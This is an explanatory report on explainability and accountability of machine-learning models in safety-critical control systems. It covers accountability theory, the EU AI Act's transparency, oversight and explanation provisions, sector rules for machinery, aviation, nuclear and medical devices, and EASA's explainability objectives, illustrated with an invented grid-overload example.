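# Explainability and accountability of machine learning in safety-critical control systems

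## What explainability and accountability mean in a control system

A control system measures a physical process and acts on it to keep it within limits. Autopilots, grid control rooms, chemical plants and hospital ventilators depend on such systems. Some now contain machine learning models, which engineers train on data instead of programming with explicit rules. Explainability concerns whether anyone can give an understandable account of why such a model produced a given output. Accountability concerns whether a person or organisation must account for a decision to someone who may judge it and impose consequences. The first idea comes from computer science and the second from public administration, and a control room can have one without the other, although writers on AI often treat explainability as a condition of accountability.

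### The control loop

*Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the parts of the loop as sensors, a controller, actuators and the communication between them. The entry takes its wording from the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023). Sensors measure variables such as temperature, altitude or the power on a line, and send the measurements to the controller. The controller compares them with set points, the values the process should hold, and computes a control action. Actuators (valves, breakers, switches, motors) carry out the action and so change the physical process, which engineers call the plant even when it is an aircraft or a patient. Disturbances such as a gust of wind or a jump in demand also change the plant. The sensors measure the result, and the cycle repeats.

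The controller receives a measured state *x* and computes an action *u* = π(*x*). The function π is called the policy, whether a person wrote it or an algorithm learned it. Unlike the output of a program that sorts photographs, each action changes what the sensors measure next, so one bad action can put the plant in a state where the policy performs even worse.

The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls a system safety-critical when its failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment. Its examples include flight control, train braking, ventilators and power grid control. Engineers assess risk by combining how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and they call a system safe when that risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. The safety-critical label therefore depends on how a technology is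 used. The same neural network may be harmless when a magazine article cites its demand forecasts and safety-critical when it opens circuit breakers.

### Where machine learning enters

A model can estimate the state of the plant. It takes raw readings from cameras or meters and turns them into something that a controller can use, such as the distance to a pedestrian or the voltage at a substation without a meter. The model chooses no action, but everything downstream acts on its estimate. The National Academies point out how far such estimates fall short of what safety engineers expect. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent, while established methods for conventional software support failure rates below one in a billion. (The first figure counts images and engineers usually state the second per hour of operation, so the comparison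 shows a gap without measuring it.)

A model can advise an operator (the person at the controls, such as a pilot, grid dispatcher or clinician) or act directly. An advisory system recommends an action, which is carried out only if the operator accepts it. When a model acts directly, its output goes to the actuators, and people see the effect afterwards, if at all.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), similarly sorts AI in aviation by its relationship to the human user. At Level 0 it gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision, at Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. State estimation has no fixed place on this scale, because an estimate may feed a display or an autopilot. The AI's role matters for explanation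 mainly because it affects how much time people have to read one. An operator weighing a recommendation may have minutes, but when a controller acts many times a second, only an investigator will read an explanation, after the event.

Policies are commonly trained by supervised learning or reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the algorithm receives recorded states, each with a label, such as the action an experienced operator took. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm has no labeled examples. It tries actions, often in a simulator, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

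Either way, nobody writes the policy down, so safety engineers lose a check they rely on. Conventional development starts from written requirements and derives a design from them, then code, then tests, so a reviewer can ask which requirement a given line of code serves. If the requirement is "raise an alarm when a line exceeds its rating", identifiable lines of code compare two numbers and sound the alarm. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and it would be much the same for a network that reads X-rays. The network's behaviour resides in its parameters, of which there may be millions or billions, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. EASA writes that such behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". The National Academies go further, saying that existing software safeguards are not generally compatible with technologies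 that are "not specification driven". Engineers can still write requirements for the whole model and test it against them, but they can't trace a requirement to the part that fulfils it, so they can't find a gap by reading the code.

### An invented example: the overloaded line

This example and its figures are invented. A transmission line rated at 400 MW is carrying 430 MW, 7.5 per cent above its rating. If the overload lasts, the conductors heat up and sag, and protective equipment may disconnect the line, pushing its load onto neighbouring lines. A neural network recommends opening one breaker and closing another to reroute some of the power. Before accepting the recommendation, the control-room operator runs a conventional load-flow calculation, which solves the power-balance equations for the grid as it would be after the switching. The result is 370 MW on the line.

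In the control loop, the grid is the plant, the meters are the sensors and the breakers are the actuators. The neural network is an advisory system. The operator cannot explain why it recommended one action over the others available, but can check what that action will do.

### Interpretability, explainability and transparency

These terms are not used consistently. EASA, for example, groups transparency and explainability together as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. For a control system, it helps to distinguish them.

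Interpretability is a property of the model. A trained person can follow how an interpretable model works, for instance a decision tree with a dozen questions about line loadings. The same person cannot follow an opaque model, such as the large neural network in the control room, even with full access to it. It is disputed whether an opaque model is acceptable in a safety-critical role at all.

Explainability means being able to give a particular audience a useful account of a model's output. For a small decision tree, that account is the path through the tree. An opaque model needs a separate method, applied after the output, to produce a post-hoc explanation, such as a ranking of the meter readings that most influenced a recommendation. Because a post-hoc explanation can be clear and plausible but still wrong, its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes, needs separate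 evidence.

Transparency means disclosing information about a system, whether or not that information makes the system understandable. A supplier that publishes all of a neural network's parameters, training data and test results is transparent, even though the network remains opaque. Keeping a decision tree as a trade secret is not transparent, however easy the tree is to read.

### Accountability as a relation

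Many writers on AI take their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens complains that the word has become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrow definition that can be used to establish whether accountability exists in a given case. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

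Suppose the switching goes wrong and part of a city loses power. The actor is the operating organisation, here the grid company, or possibly the operator in person. The forum is someone specific, such as the energy regulator. The actor must be obliged to give an account, so a voluntary press release does not count, and the account must include reasons as well as data. The regulator can question whether the account is complete and whether the conduct was proper, and then it passes judgement, which may be favourable. The consequences may be a fine or a disciplinary measure, but Bovens also counts informal ones such as a ruined reputation. He avoids the word "sanction" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no power to punish and leave enforcement to others.

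Theorists disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some would settle for reporting and debate. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences, though not their actual use, separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same view to AI, arguing that understanding a system does not by itself offset the power of those who run it, and that there is no accountability without a sanction. This seems right for control systems, because an operating organisation that could ignore every finding of an inquiry would have little reason to answer its questions carefully.

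The narrow meaning excludes several things that are often treated as accountability. Publishing incident statistics is transparency, but no particular forum has to examine them. Consulting residents before installing a system is participation. Control, in the sense of power over someone's conduct, is also broader than accountability, because orders and incentives direct people without requiring them to justify anything. Similarly, a device that blocks an unsafe switching action constrains the neural network without requiring anyone to answer for the network's behavior.

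Later work adds details that matter in a control room. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, treats the standards of judgement as a separate element. The regulator in the example needs a standard, such as the 400 MW rating, before it can call a switching action good or bad. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes the forum from the principal, the party that delegated the task. The grid company is the principal because it delegated switching to its operator, but the regulator may ask questions even though it delegated nothing. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), being harmed through blameworthy action is almost always enough to make a person a member of the forum.

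There is also some disagreement about when an account is due. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) reads Bovens as requiring regular reports and contrasts him with Lindberg, another theorist of accountability, who allows the principal to demand an account at any time. But Bovens's own text covers both routine reporting and being summoned after a disaster. The difference matters in practice because monthly statistics satisfy a duty to report regularly, while an unexpected demand about one switching action requires a record of that action.

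The neural network cannot be the actor. *Follow the Norm* (2026) observes that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, even though human-like design encourages users to treat them as accountable. Kun sometimes describes the AI as the agent that the forum questions, but the mechanism he proposes directs the questions to "a responsible party". *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists developers, manufacturers, deployers and users as possible actors, who answer to a court, a supervisor or an auditor. Having so many possible actors creates what Bovens calls the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to establish who contributed what, and knowing that would still not settle who deserves blame.

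*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* uses "responsibility" to include explicit obligations defined in advance. The operator is responsible for keeping the line within its rating even when no forum takes an interest. Legal liability is the legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and its requirements vary by sector and country. It can result from being called to account, but it can also arise with little inquiry into anyone's reasons, as when a manufacturer owes damages for a defective product regardless of fault. Suppliers who work across borders can also run into translation problems. Bovens notes that French, German, Spanish and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from responsibility.

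### Explaining, justifying and answering

Explaining a model means saying why it produced its output. Justifying an action means giving good reasons for taking it. Answering for an outcome means facing a forum that can judge and impose consequences. Variations on the overloaded line example show that each can occur without the other two.

Suppose first that the recommendation comes from a decision tree running in a laboratory simulator, where no one has to answer for the decision. An engineer can trace which of the tree's tests led to the recommendation. The load-flow calculation then predicts that the switching would overload a second line. The engineer has explained the model completely, but there is still no good reason to take the recommended action.

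The opaque neural network's recommendation can be tested in the same simulator, using the figures from the original example. The action reduces the flow on the line from 430 MW to 370 MW, which is below the line's rating, and creates no new overload. This result justifies the action, and would justify it equally if the recommendation had come from a colleague's hunch.

Suppose a control-room operator accepts a neural network's recommendation without running any calculation to check it, and a blackout follows. The grid company can neither explain the recommendation nor justify the operator's decision to accept it. The company must still answer to the regulator, and its poor account is likely to count against it in the regulator's judgement.

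Several authors see a closer connection between explainability and accountability. In *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on autonomous systems, Cano Córdoba (2025) calls explainability key to accountability because a system without it is hard to audit, improve or justify. He adds that courts consider intent when they judge people. His method infers something like intent by comparing how a policy behaves in a model of its surroundings with how policies optimized to reach or to avoid the harmful state behave. He leaves open who is responsible and who has to pay. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that meaningful human control requires people to understand how an AI system makes decisions.

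This is too strong as a general rule. The operator who runs the load-flow calculation can foresee the effect on the line, can refuse the recommendation, and has reasons to give the regulator. EASA accepts a related principle for AI-based tools in aviation organisations, where a tool may need no formal qualification if users fully and independently verify its outputs. However, a load-flow calculation is not independent of the neural network if both use the same faulty meter. It is also not a full check if it gives only a steady flow of 370 MW, because that figure does not describe the moments just after the breakers move or show whether a better action was available.

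The case for understanding the model is stronger when a controller acts too fast for anyone to check, and stronger still after a failure. Kun argues that accountability is meant to improve future conduct, and so adds a final step in which the forum's judgement leads to changes in the AI system. The load-flow result can show why the operator accepted a recommendation, but it does little to help an engineer find out why the neural network made a bad one and repair the network.

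## Finding out what laws and standards require

The grid company in the overloaded-line example and its supplier both need to know which rules apply to them before the company buys the neural network. No single law covers learned models in control systems. The obligations depend on what the model does in the plant, the plant's sector, and when the system first went on sale. It makes sense to ask first whether the model performs a safety function, then which sector's regulator has authority, then which general AI law also applies, and from what date.

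The most detailed general law on AI is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It places most duties on the provider, roughly the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, such as a grid company, is called the deployer.

### Does the model perform a safety function?

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and whether a control system is high-risk depends largely on the definition of "safety component". The European Union amended that definition in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever purpose the provider intended.

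The failure test matters because providers define the intended purpose themselves. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of an AI system that times the closing of lift doors. The system may be meant to improve efficiency, but it is a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. Lane assistance in a car qualifies for the same reason, even if the manufacturer sells it as a convenience. A system that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown qualifies by its purpose alone.

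The Omnibus also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, convenience, quality control and similar purposes, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. That exception does not mention property, although the definition does. It is therefore unclear whether the exclusion covers an efficiency optimiser that could wreck a turbine without endangering anyone.

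Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI safety components that help to run critical digital infrastructure, manage road traffic, or supply electricity, heating, gas or water. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, includes an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network. It excludes a tool that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline, because the existing safety systems work independently of the tool.

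The electricity examples are harder to apply. One anomaly detector is high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. Another passes anomalies in grid data to a human operator for checking. It is not high-risk, because it only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". The Commission also excludes a tool that warns the control centre of a likely outage so that operators can switch loads. It reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage, and that the tool is one of several precautions and not essential to safe operation.

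Having a human in the loop may not take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, seven weeks before the Omnibus was signed. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary of the draft, human involvement does not affect the classification, and AI systems that work together for one purpose count as a single system. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the duties by selling a state estimator and a recommender as separate products. If human checking makes no difference, the two anomaly detectors must differ in how far safe operation depends on them, which the examples do not state.

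The neural network for the overloaded line resembles both kinds of example. It only advises, and the operator can check its advice with a load-flow calculation. But it names a specific switching action, and an operator who accepts a bad one can cause an outage, so the Commission's reason for excluding the warning tool does not apply to it. The safer course is to treat the network as high-risk. The Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

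Article 6(3) also exempts systems on the Annex III list from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk of harm. A provider that uses this exemption must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, considers the exemption of limited relevance to infrastructure.

### Which regulator, and which general law?

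A sector regulator already oversees most safety-critical plants, and its rules apply whether or not the AI Act does. The Act applies to physical products through Annex I, a list of existing EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. This assessment is an independent check that the product meets the law's requirements.

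The AI Act's technical requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, which include those on lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres and medical devices. Section B includes the laws on aircraft, road vehicles and trains. For these products, the Act applies little more than its classification rule and a set of amendments to the sector laws, so Articles 13 and 14 do not bind an aircraft manufacturer directly. The sector laws are supposed to include equivalent requirements eventually.

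The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so two AI systems in the same factory can come under different laws. Machinery law covers a vision system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell, while the AI Act still applies directly to a gas monitor that commands a shutdown.

The requirements for products covered by Section A may also change. The Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt further acts by 2 August 2027 that specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection. Providers could then not have to meet some of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include transparency and human oversight, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.

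### From when?

For systems on the Annex III list, including those in electricity and water supply, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems that are high-risk because of a product law in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

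Older systems may escape the requirements for much longer. Under Article 111, a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, this protection covers the type and model, so later units of an unchanged design benefit too. If a supplier sells its first grid advisory system in November 2027, a private grid company could buy the same model in 2030 without the supplier having to meet any of the Act's high-risk duties for it. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

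Retraining a neural network on new data can change its behaviour without changing its architecture or code, and the Omnibus does not specify whether that counts as a significant change in design. Regardless of when the model was first sold, a buyer can use the contract to require the information that the Act would otherwise guarantee.

### What Article 13 requires

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13* covers the information that a provider gives the operating organisation. It requires a high-risk system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system must also come with instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear.

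The instructions must state the system's intended purpose and its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that performance or create risks, including misuse that the provider could reasonably expect. For the neural network in the control room, this might mean stating how often its recommendations relieved an overload in testing and how much worse it performed when meters were missing. The instructions must also cover human oversight measures, maintenance needs and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

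The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a system with no such ability does not seem to breach this item. Interpreting an output also requires less than understanding how the model produced it. An operator can correctly interpret a score of 0.9 as ranking one switching action above another, rather than as a 90 per cent chance that the action is safe, without knowing how the network computed it.

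This reading is open to challenge because the first sentence of Article 13 requires the system's *operation* to be transparent, which an authority could take to mean some insight into how the system works. The word "sufficiently" does not resolve this, and the technical standards that might have defined how much transparency is sufficient are among those delayed. Still, the article ties transparency to what the operating organisation needs to do with the output, and nothing in it prohibits an opaque model.

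### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Providers can build the means of oversight into the system, identify measures for the operating organisation to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or override an output and stop the system in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the article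 aims in particular to address risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data governance and robustness. Oversight therefore supplements sound engineering, and a provider cannot use it to excuse a poorly tested model.

With an advisory system, an operator might use these abilities in steps such as the load-flow check on the overloaded line. If a controller acts too fast for such checks, an operator can watch its overall behaviour and take it out of service, but cannot judge each action. Stopping it safely is also more complicated than pressing the "stop" button that the article gives as an example. A hospital ventilator must keep ventilating after its learned controller stops, so another controller has to take over.

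The article requires the supervisor to understand the system's capacities, limitations and outputs. The provider might convey these through test results, training and a good display. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what the supervisor may take into account when reading an output. Like Article 13, it doesn't require that the supervisor be able to follow the model's workings.

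### Why the public gets no explanation of an infrastructure decision

The Act gives individuals a right to an explanation, but not in this field. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer of a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to systems on the Annex III list and expressly excludes point 2, critical infrastructure. *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the exclusion covers road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

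A household that loses power after an AI-recommended switching action therefore cannot use Article 86 to make the grid company explain it. Someone harmed by an AI safety component that is high-risk only because of a product law cannot use the article either, because such a component is not on the Annex III list. The right seems designed for cases where a system assesses a particular person. Switching a power line affects thousands of people but involves no such assessment. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, uses a hiring decision and an application for public benefits to illustrate the concern about unexplained decisions.

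AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points to a right to explanation under Articles 15 and 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Those articles concern automated decisions about individuals, so they will rarely cover a switching decision made from meter readings on a transmission line.

The grid company remains accountable despite the exclusion. Steptoe notes that anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority or the energy regulator is then the forum in Bovens's terms, and the household can prompt an inquiry but cannot demand the answers itself. An operating organisation should therefore prepare its explanations for its own operators and for a technically competent investigator. Other laws, licence conditions and court proceedings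 may still require it to disclose more to the public.

### Machinery and industrial plants

Learned safety functions remain regulated when machinery moves to Section B. The Omnibus requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, and its rules on quality management, log keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French body concerned with occupational risks, accordingly describes the Machinery Regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

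The word "reflect" leaves the Commission room to adapt those requirements, so their exact wording will matter. Until machinery law has its own harmonised standards or common specifications for AI, manufacturers can follow those adopted under the AI Act. Their high-risk systems will then be presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for AI.

Outside product law, plant owners rely largely on guidance. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. The agencies advise owners to understand the risks of AI, have a sound reason for using it in the plant, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight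 and fail-safe mechanisms. They are especially sceptical of letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns security, so a manufacturer cannot use it to determine whether a learned shutdown function is reliable enough.

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with systems whose correct operation keeps a plant safe. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology by how well safety engineers can assess it. Class I technology can be developed and reviewed using existing functional safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the properties they need. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. The report also distinguishes AI used to make safety decisions automatically from AI that only helps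 engineers during development. It treats transparency and explainability as properties to weigh alongside others, such as robustness.

A technical report imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, to go further, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A company may claim to meet any requirements in a technical specification, but they are legally binding only if a law, a regulator or a contract makes them so. Anyone citing the series in a contract should first check which parts have been published.

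### Aviation

Aviation law comes under Section B, so the AI Act works through aviation rules. When the Commission adopts detailed aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the Act's technical requirements into account, but it need not copy them. This duty binds the Commission rather than the manufacturer. The Omnibus extended the duty to seven more articles of the EU's basic aviation regulation, and it has applied since 27 July 2026.

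EASA has responded with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. An NPA is a consultation document and is not binding. EASA has promised a second proposal to connect the general specifications to the rules for particular aviation domains. Even after adoption, specifications of this kind ordinarily give applicants an accepted way to show that they meet binding aviation law, but are not themselves binding.

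EASA's concept paper is more exploratory. In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. The previous issue stopped at Level 2 of EASA's scale, and the new one adds Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. Applicants can use the paper to predict what EASA will ask for, including its explainability objectives, but they still have to agree the requirements for each project with the agency.

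The industry standard is unfinished too. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, is preparing it with its American counterpart, SAE International. The standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

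ED-324 will not cover every kind of learned controller. EUROCAE plans to publish a separate report on reinforcement learning, including an analysis of what ED-324 leaves out, with a target date of June 2027. It has set the same target for further documents on use cases and supporting information. A company that trains a flight controller by reinforcement learning may therefore have a published standard for machine learning but no settled guidance on its own method.

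### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have so far published principles rather than detailed rules for AI. In 2024, the Canadian, UK and US regulators jointly issued *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators ask developers to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed, and to apply existing safety and security engineering principles. The paper also covers human and organisational factors, managing the system throughout its life, and the documentation needed to justify its use.

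The paper creates no new obligations. A nuclear operating organisation is bound by national law and the terms of its licence, under which it must satisfy the regulator that the plant is safe. Interpretability therefore matters as evidence of safety. A licensee could propose an opaque model for a safety function, but it would have to show by other means that the plant remains safe when the model is wrong. That will be much easier for a tool that schedules inspections than for one that can prevent a reactor from shutting down. In the EU, a safety component that uses machine learning in a nuclear power station might also fall under the AI Act's provision on electricity supply.

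### Medical devices

Medical regulators give the most direct guidance on what to tell users. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information to the relevant audiences, such as clinicians, patients and those who manage the device. That information covers the device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. The phrase "when available" allows for the possibility that a manufacturer may be unable to explain how a device reaches its output.

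The principles are not binding, but the three countries' approval laws are. In the EU, medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act. A high-risk AI system in a ventilator must therefore meet Articles 13 and 14 of the Act from 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits those requirements because it finds that medical device law already gives equal protection.

### How the rules compare

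The table gives the position in October 2026.

| Rule or guidance | Who must be able to understand what | How binding | Does it demand an interpretable model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The operating organisation: the output, tested performance and known limits | Law; from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for Section A products | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system: its capacities, limits and output | Law; same dates | No |
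| AI Act, Article 86 | An affected person: the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Law, but excludes critical infrastructure | No |
| Machinery Regulation | To be settled in new requirements that reflect Articles 13 and 14 | Law; AI requirements due to apply by 2 August 2028 | Articles 13 and 14 do not; final wording pending |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 and concept paper | Users, organisations and authorities: function, limitations, assumptions and outputs | Proposal and draft guidance | No |
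| ED-324/ARP6983 | Developers and certifying authorities: how the system was developed and assured | Draft industry standard | Not settled before publication |
| Nuclear regulators' joint paper | The licensee and the regulator: why the system is safe to use | Guidance; the licence and national law bind | No |
| CISA and partners' principles | Plant owners and operators: the AI's risks, limits and fail-safe arrangements | Voluntary | No |
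| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Safety engineers and assessors: whether available methods can establish the needed properties | Informative; TS 22440 is meant to add requirements | No |
| Medical device transparency principles | Clinicians, patients and others: use, performance and, when available, logic | Guidance | No |

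## Writing explanation requirements that can be tested

The AI Act requires "sufficiently transparent" operation but leaves the grid company and its supplier to decide what is sufficient. If their contract says that "the system shall be explainable", no test could show that the supplier had broken that clause, because almost any chart or paragraph on a screen explains something to somebody. A testable requirement has to name the person who receives the explanation, the decision that person must make with it, the time available, and the result that counts as success.

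*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives a definition with most of these parts. It defines an explanation as a piece of information that helps a representative of a target group understand a particular matter, in a given context and with a given goal. For the overloaded line, the representative is a trained control-room operator and the matter is one switching recommendation. The context is an alarm with minutes left to act, and the goal is a sound decision to accept or refuse the recommendation. The definition includes no measure of success, and Leue and colleagues propose adding correctness to it.

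### Who needs an explanation, and for what decision

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists eight kinds of stakeholder. Expert users, such as clinicians and remote pilots, work with the system and may have to answer for the consequences, but its outputs do not directly affect them. End users, such as car drivers, use the system and bear its effects. Prediction-recipients, such as patients, bear the effects without using it. The other five are regulators, service providers, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers.

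These stakeholders may want an explanation to check compliance with a rule, to decide how confident to be in an output, to give consent or take control, to challenge a decision, or to improve the system. All of these depend on a sixth purpose, which McDermid and colleagues call clarity. The purpose largely determines the kind of explanation they need. Someone deciding whether to act on an output needs it explained at the time, while someone challenging it needs it explained afterwards. People who improve the system need explanations of single outputs and of the model as a whole.

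McDermid and colleagues based these categories on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to confirm them. A buyer can start from this list, but it may leave someone out. McDermid and colleagues also point out that explanation methods do not justify what a model did. If a neural network gives heavy weight to one meter, the reason is how people chose the data and trained the network. A regulator's assessor therefore also needs an account of those choices.

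The content of the explanation matters too. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, apparently written some years before its release, Sheh and Monteath (2026) distinguish explanations that identify the inputs a model used from those that show how it used them. A deeper kind traces the model's behaviour to its training data, which can suggest where else the model will make the same mistake. They argue that investigators need explanations drawn from the actual decision process, but that a plausible account may be enough for someone puzzled by a service robot. A grid operator also needs an explanation drawn from the actual decision process, because a plausible but false one could persuade the operator to accept a dangerous switching action.

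Suppose the grid company's procedures allow ten minutes to bring the overloaded line back within its rating, and the switching takes three. The operator then has seven minutes to decide, including two for the load-flow calculation. The table lists what four audiences need, with invented times.

| Who | Decision | Time | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Whether to accept a switching recommendation | 7 minutes | Refuses wrong advice and accepts sound advice |
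| Supplier's engineer | What to repair after a bad recommendation | Days | Finds the cause |
| Regulator's assessor | Whether the network may enter service | Weeks | Can tell where the network performs badly |
| Incident investigator | What contributed to a blackout | Months | Can establish what the network and the operator each did |

### EASA's objectives for engineers, certifiers and investigators

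EASA's non-binding concept paper breaks explainability down into objectives that other industries can adapt. Issue 02, from March 2024, separates operational explainability, which serves the person using the system, from "development and post-ops" explainability, which serves at least engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. Unlike McDermid and colleagues, EASA does not list courts or insurers.

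The objectives apply to the applicant, the company seeking approval. Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than the end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, it describes what each group needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help find bias left after training, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours. Under EXP-03, the applicant selects and documents its explanation methods, which may cover the whole model or single outputs.

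EXP-04 to EXP-07 are closer to ordinary engineering requirements. The system must indicate its confidence in an output, based on measurements or an uncertainty calculation (EXP-04). It must also monitor whether its inputs are within the specified operating domain (EXP-05), whether its outputs are within the specified performance limits (EXP-06), and whether its confidence is high enough for use (EXP-07). Two further objectives concern recording.

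A tester can check the input monitor by feeding it readings from outside the domain and counting the warnings. EXP-05 covers the distribution of inputs as well as their range, so the test should include unusual combinations of individually normal readings. It is much harder to show that a system has no unintended behaviours, because no set of explanations can cover every state of a power grid. EASA therefore treats learning assurance, its term for evidence that the data, training and testing were sound, as a prerequisite for explainability. It also admits that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough.

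### EASA's objectives for the operator

For operational explainability, the applicant first decides which outputs need explaining (EXP-10). EASA proposes five attributes for assessing the explanations: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

An explanation is understandable if it is clear and unambiguous (EXP-11). EASA expects the operator to perceive it correctly, understand it in the context of the task and be able to carry out the intended action.

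An explanation is relevant if the operator can use it to judge whether the proposed action is appropriate (EXP-12). Relevance is the easiest of the five attributes to test, because a tester can show operators good and bad recommendations and count how many they judge correctly. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the circumstances it took into account, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. For the overloaded line, the sources may matter most. An operator who sees that a recommendation depends on a meter with a history of faults has a reason to doubt it, even if the load-flow calculation looks fine.

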